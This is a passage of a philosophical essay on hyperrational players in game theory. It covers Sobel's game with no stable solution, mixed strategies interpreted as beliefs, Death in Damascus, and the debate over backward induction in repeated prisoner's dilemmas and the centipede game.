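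People whose tie-breaking habits happen to match seem better described as fortunate than as more rational. Suppose that Row always breaks ties by steering left. She passes safely if the other person has the same habit, and collides if they have the opposite one. Her beliefs, reasoning and act could be the same in both cases, so it would be odd to call her rational in only one of them. But if her habit is not part of her rationality, then neither is her success in avoiding collisions, and we cannot count that success in favour of a theory of rational choice.

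## A game with no stable choice for either player

In matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. The loser always wishes they had chosen differently, whereas the drivers in Narrow Road can both be content once they have steered to the same side. As with the fugitive and the pursuer at the three bridges, reasoning that both players can follow can never end in a definite choice. If it led Row to show heads, Column would show tails, and Row would then want to show tails too.

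Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, makes the point with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players clap and jump, and one tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots playing it, each able to read the other's program. If each could predict the other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one robot cannot predict its opponent in time, despite having complete information about it. A more powerful program could predict them both, but it would have the same problem against some other opponent. Gibbard concludes that no program could be ideally powerful.

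Tossing a coin avoids this problem because nobody can foresee how it will land. If both players expect even odds, they have no reason to toss a coin, but they also have no reason to revise their beliefs. Sobel described a game that seems to lack even this stability.

### Sobel's proof

Sobel's example, in a note to his 1975 paper, is a zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The payoffs here are a reconstruction that fits the figures in his proof:

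| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **R2** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |

Let q be Row's probability that Column will play C1. Then R1 is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q to her, and R2 is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1. Row is indifferent between them when q is 2/3, and Column is indifferent between C1 and C2 when his probability for R1 is 2/3. In the only equilibrium, Row plays R1 and Column plays C1, each with probability 2/3. On average Row gains 5/3 and Column loses 5/3.

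A hyperrational game can resolve only in an equilibrium. Sobel supposes that this game does so, and derives a contradiction. If Row's reasoning leads her to the 2/3 mixture, Column knows this and expects to lose 5/3 whether he plays C1, C2 or any mixture of them. He therefore has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture. Row knows that he is indifferent, so by the principle of insufficient reason she treats his strategies as equally likely. R1 is now worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to her and R2 is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, while the 2/3 mixture is worth only 5/3. She therefore plays R1 for certain, which contradicts the supposition that she would mix.

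Column can choose among infinitely many mixtures, but if Row treats them all as equally likely, the chance of C1 still averages one half. The players can't settle on R1 either, because if Column expects it, he plays C1 and loses 1 instead of 3. Row would then do better with R2, Column would do better by responding with C2, and Row would go back to R1.

The argument does not work against matching pennies, because there the equal probabilities are also the equilibrium ones. Row starts out thinking that Column is equally likely to show heads or tails. She notices that he is indifferent between them, so she again treats them as equally likely, and her belief does not change. Sobel therefore claimed only that some games with a single, unevenly mixed equilibrium fail to resolve. But a small change to the payoffs makes matching pennies one of these games. If Row gains 1.02 instead of 1 when both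 coins show heads, and Column loses 1.02, then at even odds heads is worth 0.01 to Row and tails is worth 0, so she shows heads. By the same reasoning Column shows tails, and he wins.

Sobel says that the game resolves in its equilibrium only if the mixture is worth more to Row than any other strategy. No mixture ever meets this condition, so he could have reached his conclusion sooner. By that standard, matching pennies does not resolve either. His longer argument matters because it seems to show something worse, that Row has a positive reason to abandon the equilibrium.

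That depends on the step from Column's indifference to equal probabilities. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, offers some support for this step by showing that two of the axioms behind expected utility imply the principle. Someone who knows the possible states of the world but has no information about their plausibility must behave as if they were equally probable. However, it is not obvious that Row has no information. The proof began by supposing that Column would play the equilibrium mixture, which makes C1 twice as likely as C2. Sobel can answer that Row could expect this mixture only if something in Column's reasoning selected it, and nothing did. This seems right, but it only removes her reason for giving C1 a probability of 2/3, without providing a reason to give it 1/2.

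As usual, the principle's results also depend on how the acts are counted. If Column could play C1 with either hand, he would have three acts, and equal probabilities would give C1 a total of 2/3, the equilibrium value. If Row could also play R1 with either hand, Sobel's argument would no longer apply to the game. It is hard to believe that such a trivial change could give two perfect reasoners a stable expectation that they lacked before.

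Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey rejected the search for such probabilities. As *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) reports, they observed that expected utility theory has no standard of rationality for forming probabilities about other players' choices. They regarded how players form these probabilities as an empirical matter. Ordinary players can draw on their experience of other people, but hyperrational players can rely only on the game and one another's rationality. Without the principle of insufficient reason, Row may have no probability for C1 and so no expected values to compare, in which case the game fails to resolve for a simpler reason than Sobel's.

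### Games with no solution and games with several

Rabinowicz (1992), in *Tortuous labyrinth*, keeps the principle of insufficient reason and builds a general account on it. His hyperrational players start from common knowledge of the payoff table, their independence and their rationality. They derive probabilities from this information with the help of the principle, then use them to maximise expected utility. He calls a potential solution of such a game a "complete probabilistic equilibrium", and finds that some games have none and others have more than one.

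A similar, simple rule shows how both can happen. Each player assigns zero probability to the other's acts that would not be maximising, and equal probabilities to those that would be. A solution is a pair of beliefs that follows this rule for both players at once.

| Game | Solutions under the simple rule |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies | One: both expect even odds |
| Sobel's game | None |
| Whiff and Poof's buttons | Two: both expect pushing, or both expect refraining |
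| Narrow Road | Three: both expect left, both expect right, or both expect even odds |

In Sobel's game, if each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, R1 is best for Row and C2 is best for Column, who expects to lose 1 with C2 and 2 with C1. But once Column sees that only R1 is maximising for Row, he can no longer give R2 a probability of one half. If he becomes certain of R1, he switches to C1, and the cycle begins.

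Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, identify what is wrong with relying on equal probabilities here. They consider theories that pick out a set of plausible acts for each player, and they impose two conditions. Rationality requires that all of a player's plausible acts be best replies to a single belief. Inheritance requires that plausible acts remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. Best replies to even odds satisfy rationality but can violate inheritance. Brandl and Brandt show this with a different table, but Sobel's shows it too. R1 and C2 are the best replies to even odds, but C2 stops being plausible once the row player discards R2.

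Brandl and Brandt prove that, for almost all two-player zero-sum games, only one theory meets both conditions. On this theory, an act is plausible exactly when it has positive probability in the equilibrium. They don't need to assume that the players know each other to be rational. In Sobel's game, however, R1, R2, C1 and C2 are all plausible on this theory. The theory doesn't specify their probabilities, so it can't determine which act Row should choose.

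There may be no such theory outside zero-sum games. Brandl and Brandt construct a game with four acts for one player, three for the other and a single equilibrium. Leaving out one of the first player's acts leads to a different solution than leaving out another. Inheritance requires both solutions to remain plausible when both acts are left out, but no single belief can then justify all the acts involved. So even a game with a unique equilibrium may have no consistent way of narrowing down the acts.

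### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Some of the difficulty comes from asking Row to choose a mixture. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets random strategies as expressions of players' uncertainty. On this interpretation, Row plays either R1 or R2 without randomising, and the 2/3 is Column's probability that she will play R1.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know the probabilities each gives to the other's choices, those probabilities form an equilibrium. We can see why in Sobel's game. Suppose Row gives C1 a probability of 0.6. Then R1 is worth 1.8 to her and R2 is worth 1.4. Column knows this and is certain that she will play R1, so he plays C1. But Row knows that too, so she should be certain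 of C1 instead of 60 per cent confident. The players' beliefs are consistent with this reasoning only if both probabilities are 2/3.

Gibbard likes this interpretation because it does not require an indifferent player to adopt one particular mixture. In his example, Dick and Jane play a zero-sum game. Jane may choose a definite act, and may even be incapable of randomising, as long as Dick doesn't know which act she is the type to choose. Gibbard suggests the correct theory of rationality may allow both acts. Dick could then know everything about Jane's situation and her rationality without knowing what she will do. But Gibbard also says Dick might not know even the probabilities of her acts, and admits that he cannot make the theory fully satisfactory.

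The belief interpretation answers the complaint that neither player has a reason to toss a coin, but it does not determine what either will choose. If Row gives C1 a probability of 2/3, she can rationally choose either R1 or R2. The interpretation also needs an explanation of how the players come to have these beliefs, because Brandenburger and Aumann assume that the players know each other's probabilities.

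Aumann's 1987 explanation relied on the common prior assumption, that people's probabilities differ only because their information does. Row receives some private information that leads her to play R1 or R2. Before she receives it, she and Column assign the same probability to its leading her to play R1. Sugden concludes that this information must be some sort of psychological impulse, since it must move Row to one act while leaving her indifferent between the two. In Sobel's game, both players would have to believe that Row's impulse towards R1 has a probability of exactly 2/3. We would then have discovered by pure deduction what rational people must believe about a psychological mechanism. Sugden calls this "an astounding result" and rejects the assumption that leads to it.

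Aumann had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Sugden replies that the evidence may not determine what to believe, so two people with the same evidence may rationally disagree, though reason cannot require them to. Aumann's argument needs a valid way of reasoning from any given information to a unique set of beliefs, and nobody has shown that there is one. Without a common prior, common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose rationalisable acts, as *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* explains. In Sobel's game every act is rationalisable, because R1 is the best reply to C2, C2 to R2, R2 to C1, and C1 to R1.

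*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle 1990) supports Aumann's position from a weaker assumption. It extends to games the principle that rational people leave no opportunity for arbitrage, meaning that nobody else can make a certain profit from them. This would make the equilibrium beliefs less of a stipulation, but it would not help hyperrational players if those beliefs still depended on a private impulse. Sobel's players have no relevant information that the others lack, and Row's impulse is relevant to Column because he could exploit it if he knew which option it inclined her towards.

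John Harsanyi had proposed a more ordinary source of private information in 1973. He suggested that each player's true payoffs differ from those in the table by small random amounts that only that player knows. Suppose that Row gets a bonus for playing R1 and Column gets one for playing C1. Each bonus is equally likely to be any number between −0.1 and 0.1, and a negative bonus is a penalty. In equilibrium, Row plays R1 unless her penalty for doing so exceeds about 0.034, and Column plays C1 unless his exceeds about 0.032. Row therefore plays R1 about 67.2 per cent of the time and Column plays C1 about 66.1 per cent of the time. As the bonuses become smaller, both figures approach 2/3.

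Outside borderline cases, each player now has a single best act, yet neither can predict what the other will do. This could well explain how ordinary people act with roughly the equilibrium frequencies without tossing coins. But Sugden objects that this approach avoids the problem only by denying that the original table could be accurate. Hyperrational players know one another's true payoffs. If they also learned the bonuses, they would be playing a slightly different version of Sobel's game and would face the same problem.

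### Death in Damascus

A single person can face much the same problem. In 1978 Gibbard and William Harper described a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book already lists either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, but he can't change what is in the book.

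Suppose that surviving is worth 10 to him, the journey costs 1, and he is certain that the prediction is correct. If p is his probability that he will go to Aleppo, it is also his probability that Death will be there. Going then has a causal expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p, and staying has a value of 10p. The more confident he is that he will go, the better it looks to stay, and the more confident he is that he will stay, the better it looks to go. (An evidential reasoner expects to die either way and saves himself the journey.)

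Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps revising his beliefs about what he will do. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later applied this approach to cases like Death in Damascus. The man should not act on his first calculation, because its result is evidence about where Death will be. Suppose he starts with p at 0.5 and at each step changes it by a fiftieth of the difference in value between going and staying. Staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so p falls to 0.48. The difference is now 0.6, so p falls to 0.468, then to about 0.461, and so on towards 0.45. There, going and staying are both worth 4.5, so he has no reason to revise further.

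On Joyce's view, the man may now do either. A natural objection is that as soon as he sets off for Aleppo, he will think that Death is there and wish he had stayed. A defender can reply that he gets this evidence only by making up his mind. If he refused to act until he had made a choice that still looked best, he would never act.

*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) distinguishes being unsure about one's act while deliberating from adopting a mixed strategy. Someone who adopts a mixed strategy chooses to be less certain of what she will do than she could be. The man in Damascus is uncertain only because he has not finished deliberating. If he were still uncertain afterwards, Zollman would say that he had chosen a mixed strategy.

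In Gibbard's later example, which has no predictor, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke. If you decide to smoke, you learn that it is probably dangerous for you, and if you decide to refrain, you learn that it is probably safe. Gibbard concludes that these problems arise when someone's act is evidence about something the act can't affect, even without a rational opponent. He wonders whether there is any ideally rational choice in the smoking case. A more rational being could see what you are disposed to do, infer whether you have the gene, and choose accordingly, but you are not clever enough to do this to yourself.

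Two people deliberating about each other may not settle, even if each would settle alone. Suppose Row and Column use the same rule in Sobel's game, starting from even odds, and each can follow the other's deliberation. R1 is better than R2 by 1, so the probability of R1 rises to 0.52. C2 is better than C1 by 1, so the probability of C1 falls to 0.48. Row has moved towards 2/3 and Column away from it. If they continue, their probabilities circle the equilibrium, moving slightly further from it with each step, until one player becomes certain of an act.

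Other procedures do reach the equilibrium. For example, each player could repeatedly imagine her best reply to everything she has imagined the other doing so far, and treat the frequency of each imagined act as its probability. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge on equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But Sugden objected to such procedures in the fire game that nobody has shown that a rational player must follow any particular one. His objection is more serious here, because the choice of procedure determines whether the players reach stable beliefs at all. Even if they do, they are indifferent between their acts, so Row still has no reason to choose R1 over R2.

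### What would give Row a reason to mix

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual explanation for randomising in matching pennies. An opponent who can predict your choice will win, so you should make it unpredictable even to yourself. This would be a good reason if your opponent would have foreseen whatever strategy you adopted, but not how your coin would land. Suppose that Row plays R1 with probability p and Column makes his best reply. Row's expected payoff is then the smaller of 3 − 2p and 4p − 1. She expects 1 if she plays R1 for certain, −1 if she plays R2 for certain, and 1 if she tosses a fair coin. Her only best choice is the equilibrium mixture, where p is 2/3 and she expects 5/3.

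The same calculation shows how much each strategy guarantees Row, whatever Column does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that players of zero-sum games always have strategies that guarantee them the equilibrium value. A cautious player might mix for that reason alone, but a causal maximiser chooses by expected payoff. If she gives C1 a probability of one half, she prefers R1, with its expected payoff of 2, to the equilibrium mix, which guarantees her an average of 5/3.

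Zollman discusses a decision rule under which such guarantees would matter. When someone's evidence supports only a range of probabilities, the rule requires them to choose the act whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. If Row has no evidence about what Column will do, her range for C1 runs from 0 to 1, and the rule requires the 2/3 mixture. Zollman's general objection to this kind of rule applies here. Suppose Row rolls a die to decide, and the die selects R2. The lowest value of R2 is −1, so she now wants to roll again, and wishes she had played R1, whose lowest value is 1. Also, if she knows that Column follows the same rule, she knows that he will play C1 with probability 2/3. She then has a precise probability and is indifferent again.

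So the clearest reason to mix depends on Column foreseeing whatever Row might do, which Sobel does not assume. Gibbard explains why such foresight is easy to assume by mistake. If Row learns that she is going to play R1, she can reasonably conclude that Column expects it. It does not follow that he would expect R1 if she were to play it, whatever the right answer is.

Gibbard compares this to an arithmetic test. He imagines that he has won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and can collect the money only if he marks the correct total on a list. He is good at sums, so if he is going to mark $130, then the total is $130. But it would be foolish to mark $130 because it is more than $125. He has to ask what would happen if he marked $130, and if the total is $125, he would get nothing.

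Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that players who know each other's strategies can't be choosing independently. Frahm asks why Row should be able to treat Column's strategy as fixed while she is still comparing her own. If Column knows what Row does, Column might have responded differently had she chosen differently. Frahm quotes Mathias Risse's description of two transparent agents who abandon an equilibrium together, because each knows that if he deviated, the other would too.

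This does not follow from knowledge alone. As in the prisoner's dilemma, Column can know what Row will do even though he would have been wrong if she had done something else. Frahm's argument needs the stronger assumption that Column's belief would have matched whatever she chose. Still, matching pennies does create a conflict, because two rational players whose choices are independent can't both know which side the other will show. If they did, one of them would be knowingly losing. Sobel's definition avoids this conflict, because his players know each other's choices only if their reasoning leads to choices.

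Ismail (2022) draws a more general conclusion. He replaces the assumption that players know each other's probabilities with a "mutual assumption of rationality and correctness", and proves that this can hold in every two-player zero-sum game but not in every game with n players. The contradiction depends on letting one player's correct prediction follow whatever another player chooses, so that each chooses as if she were moving first. In the example of the movies and the library, Row goes to the movies, expecting Column to foresee this and join her, while Column goes to the library, expecting the same of Row, and they can't both be right. In Sobel's game, the same reasoning leads Row to expect a gain of 5/3 and Column to expect a loss of 5/3, which are consistent, so Ismail's contradiction does not arise. The contradiction also relies on a link between the players' choices and predictions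 that Sobel and Gibbard both reject.

### Incompleteness

In a zero-sum game, no outcome is worse for both players than some other outcome. Sobel's game is therefore relevant only to the complaint that maximisers sometimes reach no determinate result. Gauthier thought this indeterminacy counted against maximising, and that constrained maximisation was always possible.

Sobel replied that constrained maximisers have the same trouble when they cannot make agreements. This reply is even stronger here than in coordination problems, where an agreement might help. Row and Column have nothing to agree on, because any change that benefits one harms the other, so constrained maximisers would be in the same position as ordinary ones even if they could make binding agreements. Sobel also doubted that agreements would always help Gauthier's agents even where there was something to agree on. They keep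 an agreement only if everyone expects everyone else to keep it, and Sobel thought this might leave each waiting for the others to go first.

Such a gap may not be a defect. Sugden points out that we can infer that a game's only equilibrium is its solution only if we first assume that the game has a solution. He compares this assumption to requiring a theory of individual choice to settle every decision. On the view he takes from Hume, reason helps people achieve ends that reason did not give them. That view doesn't imply that reason must always determine what to do.

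Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, similarly deny that such gaps are a failure of equilibrium theory. They argue that the theory shows when logical ability and beliefs about payoffs are enough for a decision, and when players need something else, such as social norms. This is plausible for Narrow Road, where a norm of steering left would give both drivers what they want. But a norm does not help in Sobel's game. If it required Row to play R1, Column would play C1, and Row would break the norm. If it required both to use the 2/3 mixture, neither player would have a reason to break it or to follow it.

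Sobel's position is reasonable if causal maximising is only a standard for judging acts given an agent's probabilities. If Row gives C1 a probability of 2/3, both R1 and R2 meet the standard, and she can pick either. If she has no probability for C1, she cannot apply the standard, but she would also need that probability to rank acts by expected value in a different way. Gauthier's complaint is stronger against the ambition to say what perfectly rational and informed people would do in every game. Nobody has found an answer to Sobel's game that both players could know and would also have a reason to follow.

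## Repeated dilemmas and the centipede game

If Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma ten times instead of once, each can see what the other did in earlier rounds. Row might then cause Column to cooperate later by cooperating now, and a causal maximiser has to take this into account. Suppose Column starts by cooperating and then copies Row's previous move. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row gets 12 if she always defects, but 21 if she cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last. Always defecting is therefore not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, and Row needs a view about how Column would respond to her.

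If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, a well-known argument seems to supply that view. *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* traces it to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect, whatever has happened before. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten regardless, so neither can gain later by cooperating now, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two causal maximisers who follow it get 10 each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 20 each, and the loss grows with the number of rounds.

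The players need more knowledge the further back the argument goes. In round ten, Row only has to be rational. In round nine she must also know that Column is rational, and in round eight she must also know that Column knows that she is rational. Common knowledge of rationality is enough for a series of any finite length.

David Hume described a very short version with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither cares about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. If Row helps on the first day, Column gets 3 by staying at home on the second day and 2 by returning the favour, so he stays at home. Row foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

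Backward induction leads to a good result when the players want the same thing. Row knows that Column will join her if he sees her tending the fire, so she tends it. J. L. Mackie observed that people often solve coordination problems this way, with one happening to move first and the other adapting. Sobel, in *Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, objected that hyperrational maximisers "never just happen to move" and need reasons to move. Backward induction therefore helps them coordinate on tending the fire only if the rules of the game determine who moves first.

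### Teaching by example

Sobel wrote that paper in 1976 as a reply to the philosopher David Braybrooke, who thought that a series of dilemmas could lead pairs of maximisers to cooperate. One player could show that she was ready to reciprocate, the other would come to expect it, and each round of cooperation would strengthen the expectation. Neighbours might learn this way to respect each other's property, and perhaps even to keep promises. Braybrooke thought that this would require favourable conditions, and that even then maximisers would fail to cooperate in dilemmas with many players.

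Sobel replied that hyperrational maximisers cannot teach one another or set precedents. Ordinary people look at someone's past conduct to find out what she is like, but hyperrational players already know how the others reason. Gibbard had seen nothing irrational in relying on induction from past promise-keeping. Sobel called such induction "always unnecessary" rather than irrational, because hyperrational players could project one another's past acts only to very similar cases, where they would not need the projection. He applied this to every kind of series, including repeated coordination problems and series of unknown length. He made an exception for players with "untraditional" motives, who care about the past for its own sake, for example because they value returning favours.

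For this argument to rule out teaching, an unexpected act of cooperation must not change what Column expects from Row. If she cooperated in the first round, he would have to treat it as a slip and keep predicting her later moves on the assumption that she is rational. Sobel had made a similar point about a single dilemma, where a player could make a mistake that her partner didn't foresee. But that partner acted without having seen the mistake, whereas Column would see Row's cooperation before the next round, and it is less obvious that he should ignore it.

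Series of unknown length raise a further problem, because they have no last round from which to start the induction. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d that another will follow, and that Column will cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Row always cooperates, she expects 2/(1 − d) in total. If she defects from now on, she expects 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

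d ≥ 1/2.

So two players who both follow Column's policy are in equilibrium as long as the series has at least an even chance of continuing. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Choosing between these policies is like choosing between tending the fire and idling. If Sobel is right, the players can't use the early rounds to show each other which equilibrium to expect.

*The Success of Hyperrational Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1989), a response to Sobel, accepts that hyperrational players reason deductively and cannot learn to cooperate from example, but argues that they would still cooperate in a series of indefinite length. It relies on a principle of disaster avoidance for players who can rank the probabilities of outcomes but cannot put numbers on them. In a Hobbesian state of nature, constant mutual defection is a disaster. A player who cooperates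 in the first round, is exploited, and defects from then on ends up only one unit worse off than if she had defected from the start. Since defecting at the start makes disaster almost certain and cooperating makes it much less likely, she should cooperate.

On this response, the principle doesn't apply where mutual defection is bad but not disastrous. A more basic problem is that cooperating makes disaster less likely only if Row's cooperating now makes Column more likely to cooperate later, and Sobel thought it would not. The principle of disaster avoidance can't itself give Row a reason to believe that it would. If she did have such a reason, and the effect were large enough to be worth risking one unit, ordinary causal maximising would already require her to cooperate.

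### Sugden's centipede

The dispute is easier to see in a shorter game, the centipede, which the economist Robert Rosenthal invented in 1981. Sugden discusses a version with three moves. Row moves first and may stop the game or continue. If she continues, she pays £1 to a bank, the bank pays Column £10, and Column gets the same choice. If he continues too, he pays £1, the bank pays Row £10, and Row makes the last move. She can either stop or pay £1 so that Column gets another £10.

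| What happens | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Row stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| Row continues, Column stops | −1 | 10 |
| Both continue, then Row stops | 9 | 9 |
| Both continue, then Row continues again | 8 | 19 |

At the last move, Row prefers 9 to 8, so she would stop. Column knows this, so at his move he expects 9 from continuing and 10 from stopping, and he would stop. Row knows that, so at the first move she expects −1 from continuing and 0 from stopping. She stops at once, and both players get nothing, although they would have got 9 each if both had been generous once.

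Here, too, a player can gain from being known not to maximise. If Column knew that Row would be generous at the last move, he would continue in order to get 19, and Row would get 8. If Row knew that Column always repaid a favour, she would continue, he would repay her, and they would get 9 each.

### What Column would think

Backward induction assumes that if Row continued at the first move, Column would still expect her to stop at the last. But it also implies that a rational Row would stop at the first move, so if she continues, Column might doubt that she is rational.

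He wouldn't need much doubt to change his mind. Let p be his probability that Row will make the last generous move. Stopping is worth 10 to him, and continuing is worth

19p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 10p,

so he continues if p is above 0.1. Now let r be Row's probability, before her first move, that Column would continue. If she continues and plans to stop at her next move, she expects 9r − (1 − r) = 10r − 1, which is more than 0 if r is also above 0.1. So Row should continue if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that this would make Column more than 10 per cent confident of her generosity. She doesn't have to be generous. She can be a perfect maximiser who takes her 9 at the last move and profits from Column's mistake about her.

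Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, credit this paradox to Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny. If continuing would make Column doubt Row's rationality, and she would gain from his doubt, then continuing seems rational for her, though it was supposed to be irrational. But if Column can work this out, he has no reason to doubt her rationality when she continues, so he should stop.

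Some critics conclude from this that common knowledge of rationality is incoherent in such a game. Bicchieri (1989), in *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, derived a contradiction from the players' rationality and their common knowledge of the theory of the game, but thought that no contradiction arises if they have only the beliefs that the induction needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the induction needs little in a three-move centipede. Each player must be rational and know that the other is, and Row must know that Column knows that she is rational. Row then stops at once. If Column also knows everything that Row knows, he can work out that she will stop and that he will never get to move. If he does get to move, he has to give up something he thought he knew. Reny concluded that common knowledge of rationality is possible only in games where play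 by backward induction reaches every point at which someone could move.

Sugden argues that if stopping is rational for Row, it must have at least as high an expected value as continuing. To compare the two, she has to ask what would happen if she continued. Under common knowledge of rationality this question has no answer, because Column would then face a move he knew could not happen. Sugden concludes that common knowledge of rationality cannot hold in this game.

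He then tries the weaker assumption that the players start with a common belief in rationality and keep it for as long as they can without contradiction. If Row continues, Column must give up part of this belief and conclude that Row is irrational, or that she thinks he is, or that she thinks he thinks she is. Sugden sees nothing irrational in Column's choosing the first explanation, or in Row's expecting him to. But the assumption still implies that Row stops, even though stopping would be the wrong choice if she expected p to be above 0.1. So an assumption that seemed to be only about rational people also limits what they may believe about how irrational people behave. Sugden thinks that this limit needs a separate theory of irrationality, which game theorists aren't entitled to assume without argument.

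Reinhard Selten had proposed such a theory, in which irrational moves are random slips, like those of a trembling hand. One slip doesn't make another more likely, so p stays very small and Column stops. Many critics have found this unconvincing as psychology. If someone has cooperated nine times in a row when, according to the theory, she should have defected, it is hard to believe that each move was an accident.

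Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, makes a related objection in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He argues that a rational player stays on the expected path because of what she estimates would happen if she left it, and that the other players would be foolish to ignore the evidence of irrationality that her departure gave them. He also thinks that game theorists have been too quick to dismiss some of the centipede's other equilibria. In one equilibrium of Sugden's version, Row stops at once, but Column would have continued with probability 0.1. Row's expected payoff is then 0 whether she stops or continues, so it would be just as rational for her to continue. If Column were slightly more likely to continue, Row would have a positive reason to do so.

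### Aumann's theorem

The most prominent defence of backward induction is a theorem Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). In games where the players move in turn and see every earlier move, common knowledge of rationality implies that play follows the backward-induction path. Here a player is rational only if she would act rationally at every point where she might have to move, including points she knows the players won't reach. Aumann called this "substantive rationality", and much of the criticism concerned these hypothetical moves.

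Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that a weaker assumption is enough for the centipede, namely that the players have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. The proof considers the furthest point that play could reach under this assumption. If it were Row's last move, she would stop there, and Column would have known this at his own move. He would then have knowingly continued for 9 when he could have stopped for 10, which is irrational. So play cannot get beyond Column's move. If that were the furthest point, Column would stop there, and Row would have knowingly continued for −1 when she could have stopped for 0, which is also irrational. So play cannot get beyond Row's first move.

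This proof makes no claim about what anyone would do after an irrational move, so it avoids the charge of incoherence. Aumann admits that it doesn't extend to all games. It also leaves Binmore's complaint largely unanswered. The proof shows that Row stops if the assumption holds. But she is a causal maximiser, so stopping is rational for her only if she gives Column no more than a 10 per cent chance of continuing. If she gave him a higher chance, she would continue, and the assumption would be false. The theorem therefore applies only to players whose beliefs about an unexpected move already favour stopping, and it doesn't explain why ideally rational players must have such beliefs. Binmore returned to the dispute in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), where he accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge" suitably.

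Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward induction solution, which seems to contradict Aumann's 1995 theorem. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that both theorems are correct but use different meanings of the claim that a player would be rational if she reached a certain point. Aumann judges her plan for that point by what she knows now, while Stalnaker judges it by what she would know if she got there, when surprising moves might have changed her beliefs.

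An example from Halpern, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that such changes of mind can also make players worse off. The order of moves is the same as in Sugden's centipede, but here both players do best if everyone continues. With illustrative payoffs, each player gets 2 if Row stops at once, 1 if Column stops, 0 if Row stops at the last move, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, both players should continue. But suppose that if Row continued, Column would change his mind about her last move and think her more than 2/3 likely to stop there. He would then stop, and each would get 1. Row knows this, so she stops at once and gets 2. Both players are rational at every point given their beliefs, and they know it, yet they miss the outcome worth 3 to each.

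### Keeping less of the common belief

In *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, Broome and Rabinowicz (1999) agree with the critics that Row might destroy the common belief in rationality by continuing, and that someone who has acted irrationally once may do so again. But they think that the induction needs only a common belief in rationality at the start, and that this belief lasts as long as nobody moves irrationally.

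Given this assumption, suppose that it would be rational for Row to continue. If she did, Column would have seen nothing irrational, so the common belief would survive. Suppose that it would also be rational for Column to continue. The belief would survive again, and Row would stop at the last move. But Column could foresee this, so it would not be rational for him to continue. He would stop, and Row could foresee that, so it would not be rational for her to continue either. The argument never requires anyone to trust a player who has already acted irrationally.

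This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the induction must contradict itself. It is less effective against Sugden, whose weaker assumption was much the same and who agreed that it implies stopping. Even after the argument has shown that continuing is irrational, Row can ask what Column would do if she continued. The common belief might then have broken down, and the assumption doesn't specify what would replace it. If Column would become more than 10 per cent confident that Row is generous, Row would do better to continue.

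Philip Pettit and Sugden had raised a similar objection about the repeated dilemma in 1989. The usual argument assumes that the players believe they will be rational in later rounds, and Pettit and Sugden argued that this assumption is unjustified. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to avoid it by arguing that two players who are rational at the start would decide always to defect, as long as they don't positively believe that they will be irrational later. This requirement is weaker, but the argument concerns what the players decide at the outset, so a critic can still ask what one of them would decide after the other had unexpectedly cooperated.

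In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), Sobel thought that the critics had made the paradox disappear by reading the conditions on the players in the indicative mood. On that reading, the players are in fact rational and well informed, but it does not follow that they would still expect defection if they had been cooperating. Sobel proposed reading the conditions subjunctively, as being about what the players would do and know even if earlier rounds had gone differently. Even after nine rounds of cooperation, each player would then be rational in the tenth and would know that the other was too. Both would therefore defect in the tenth round whatever had happened before, and the induction could begin.

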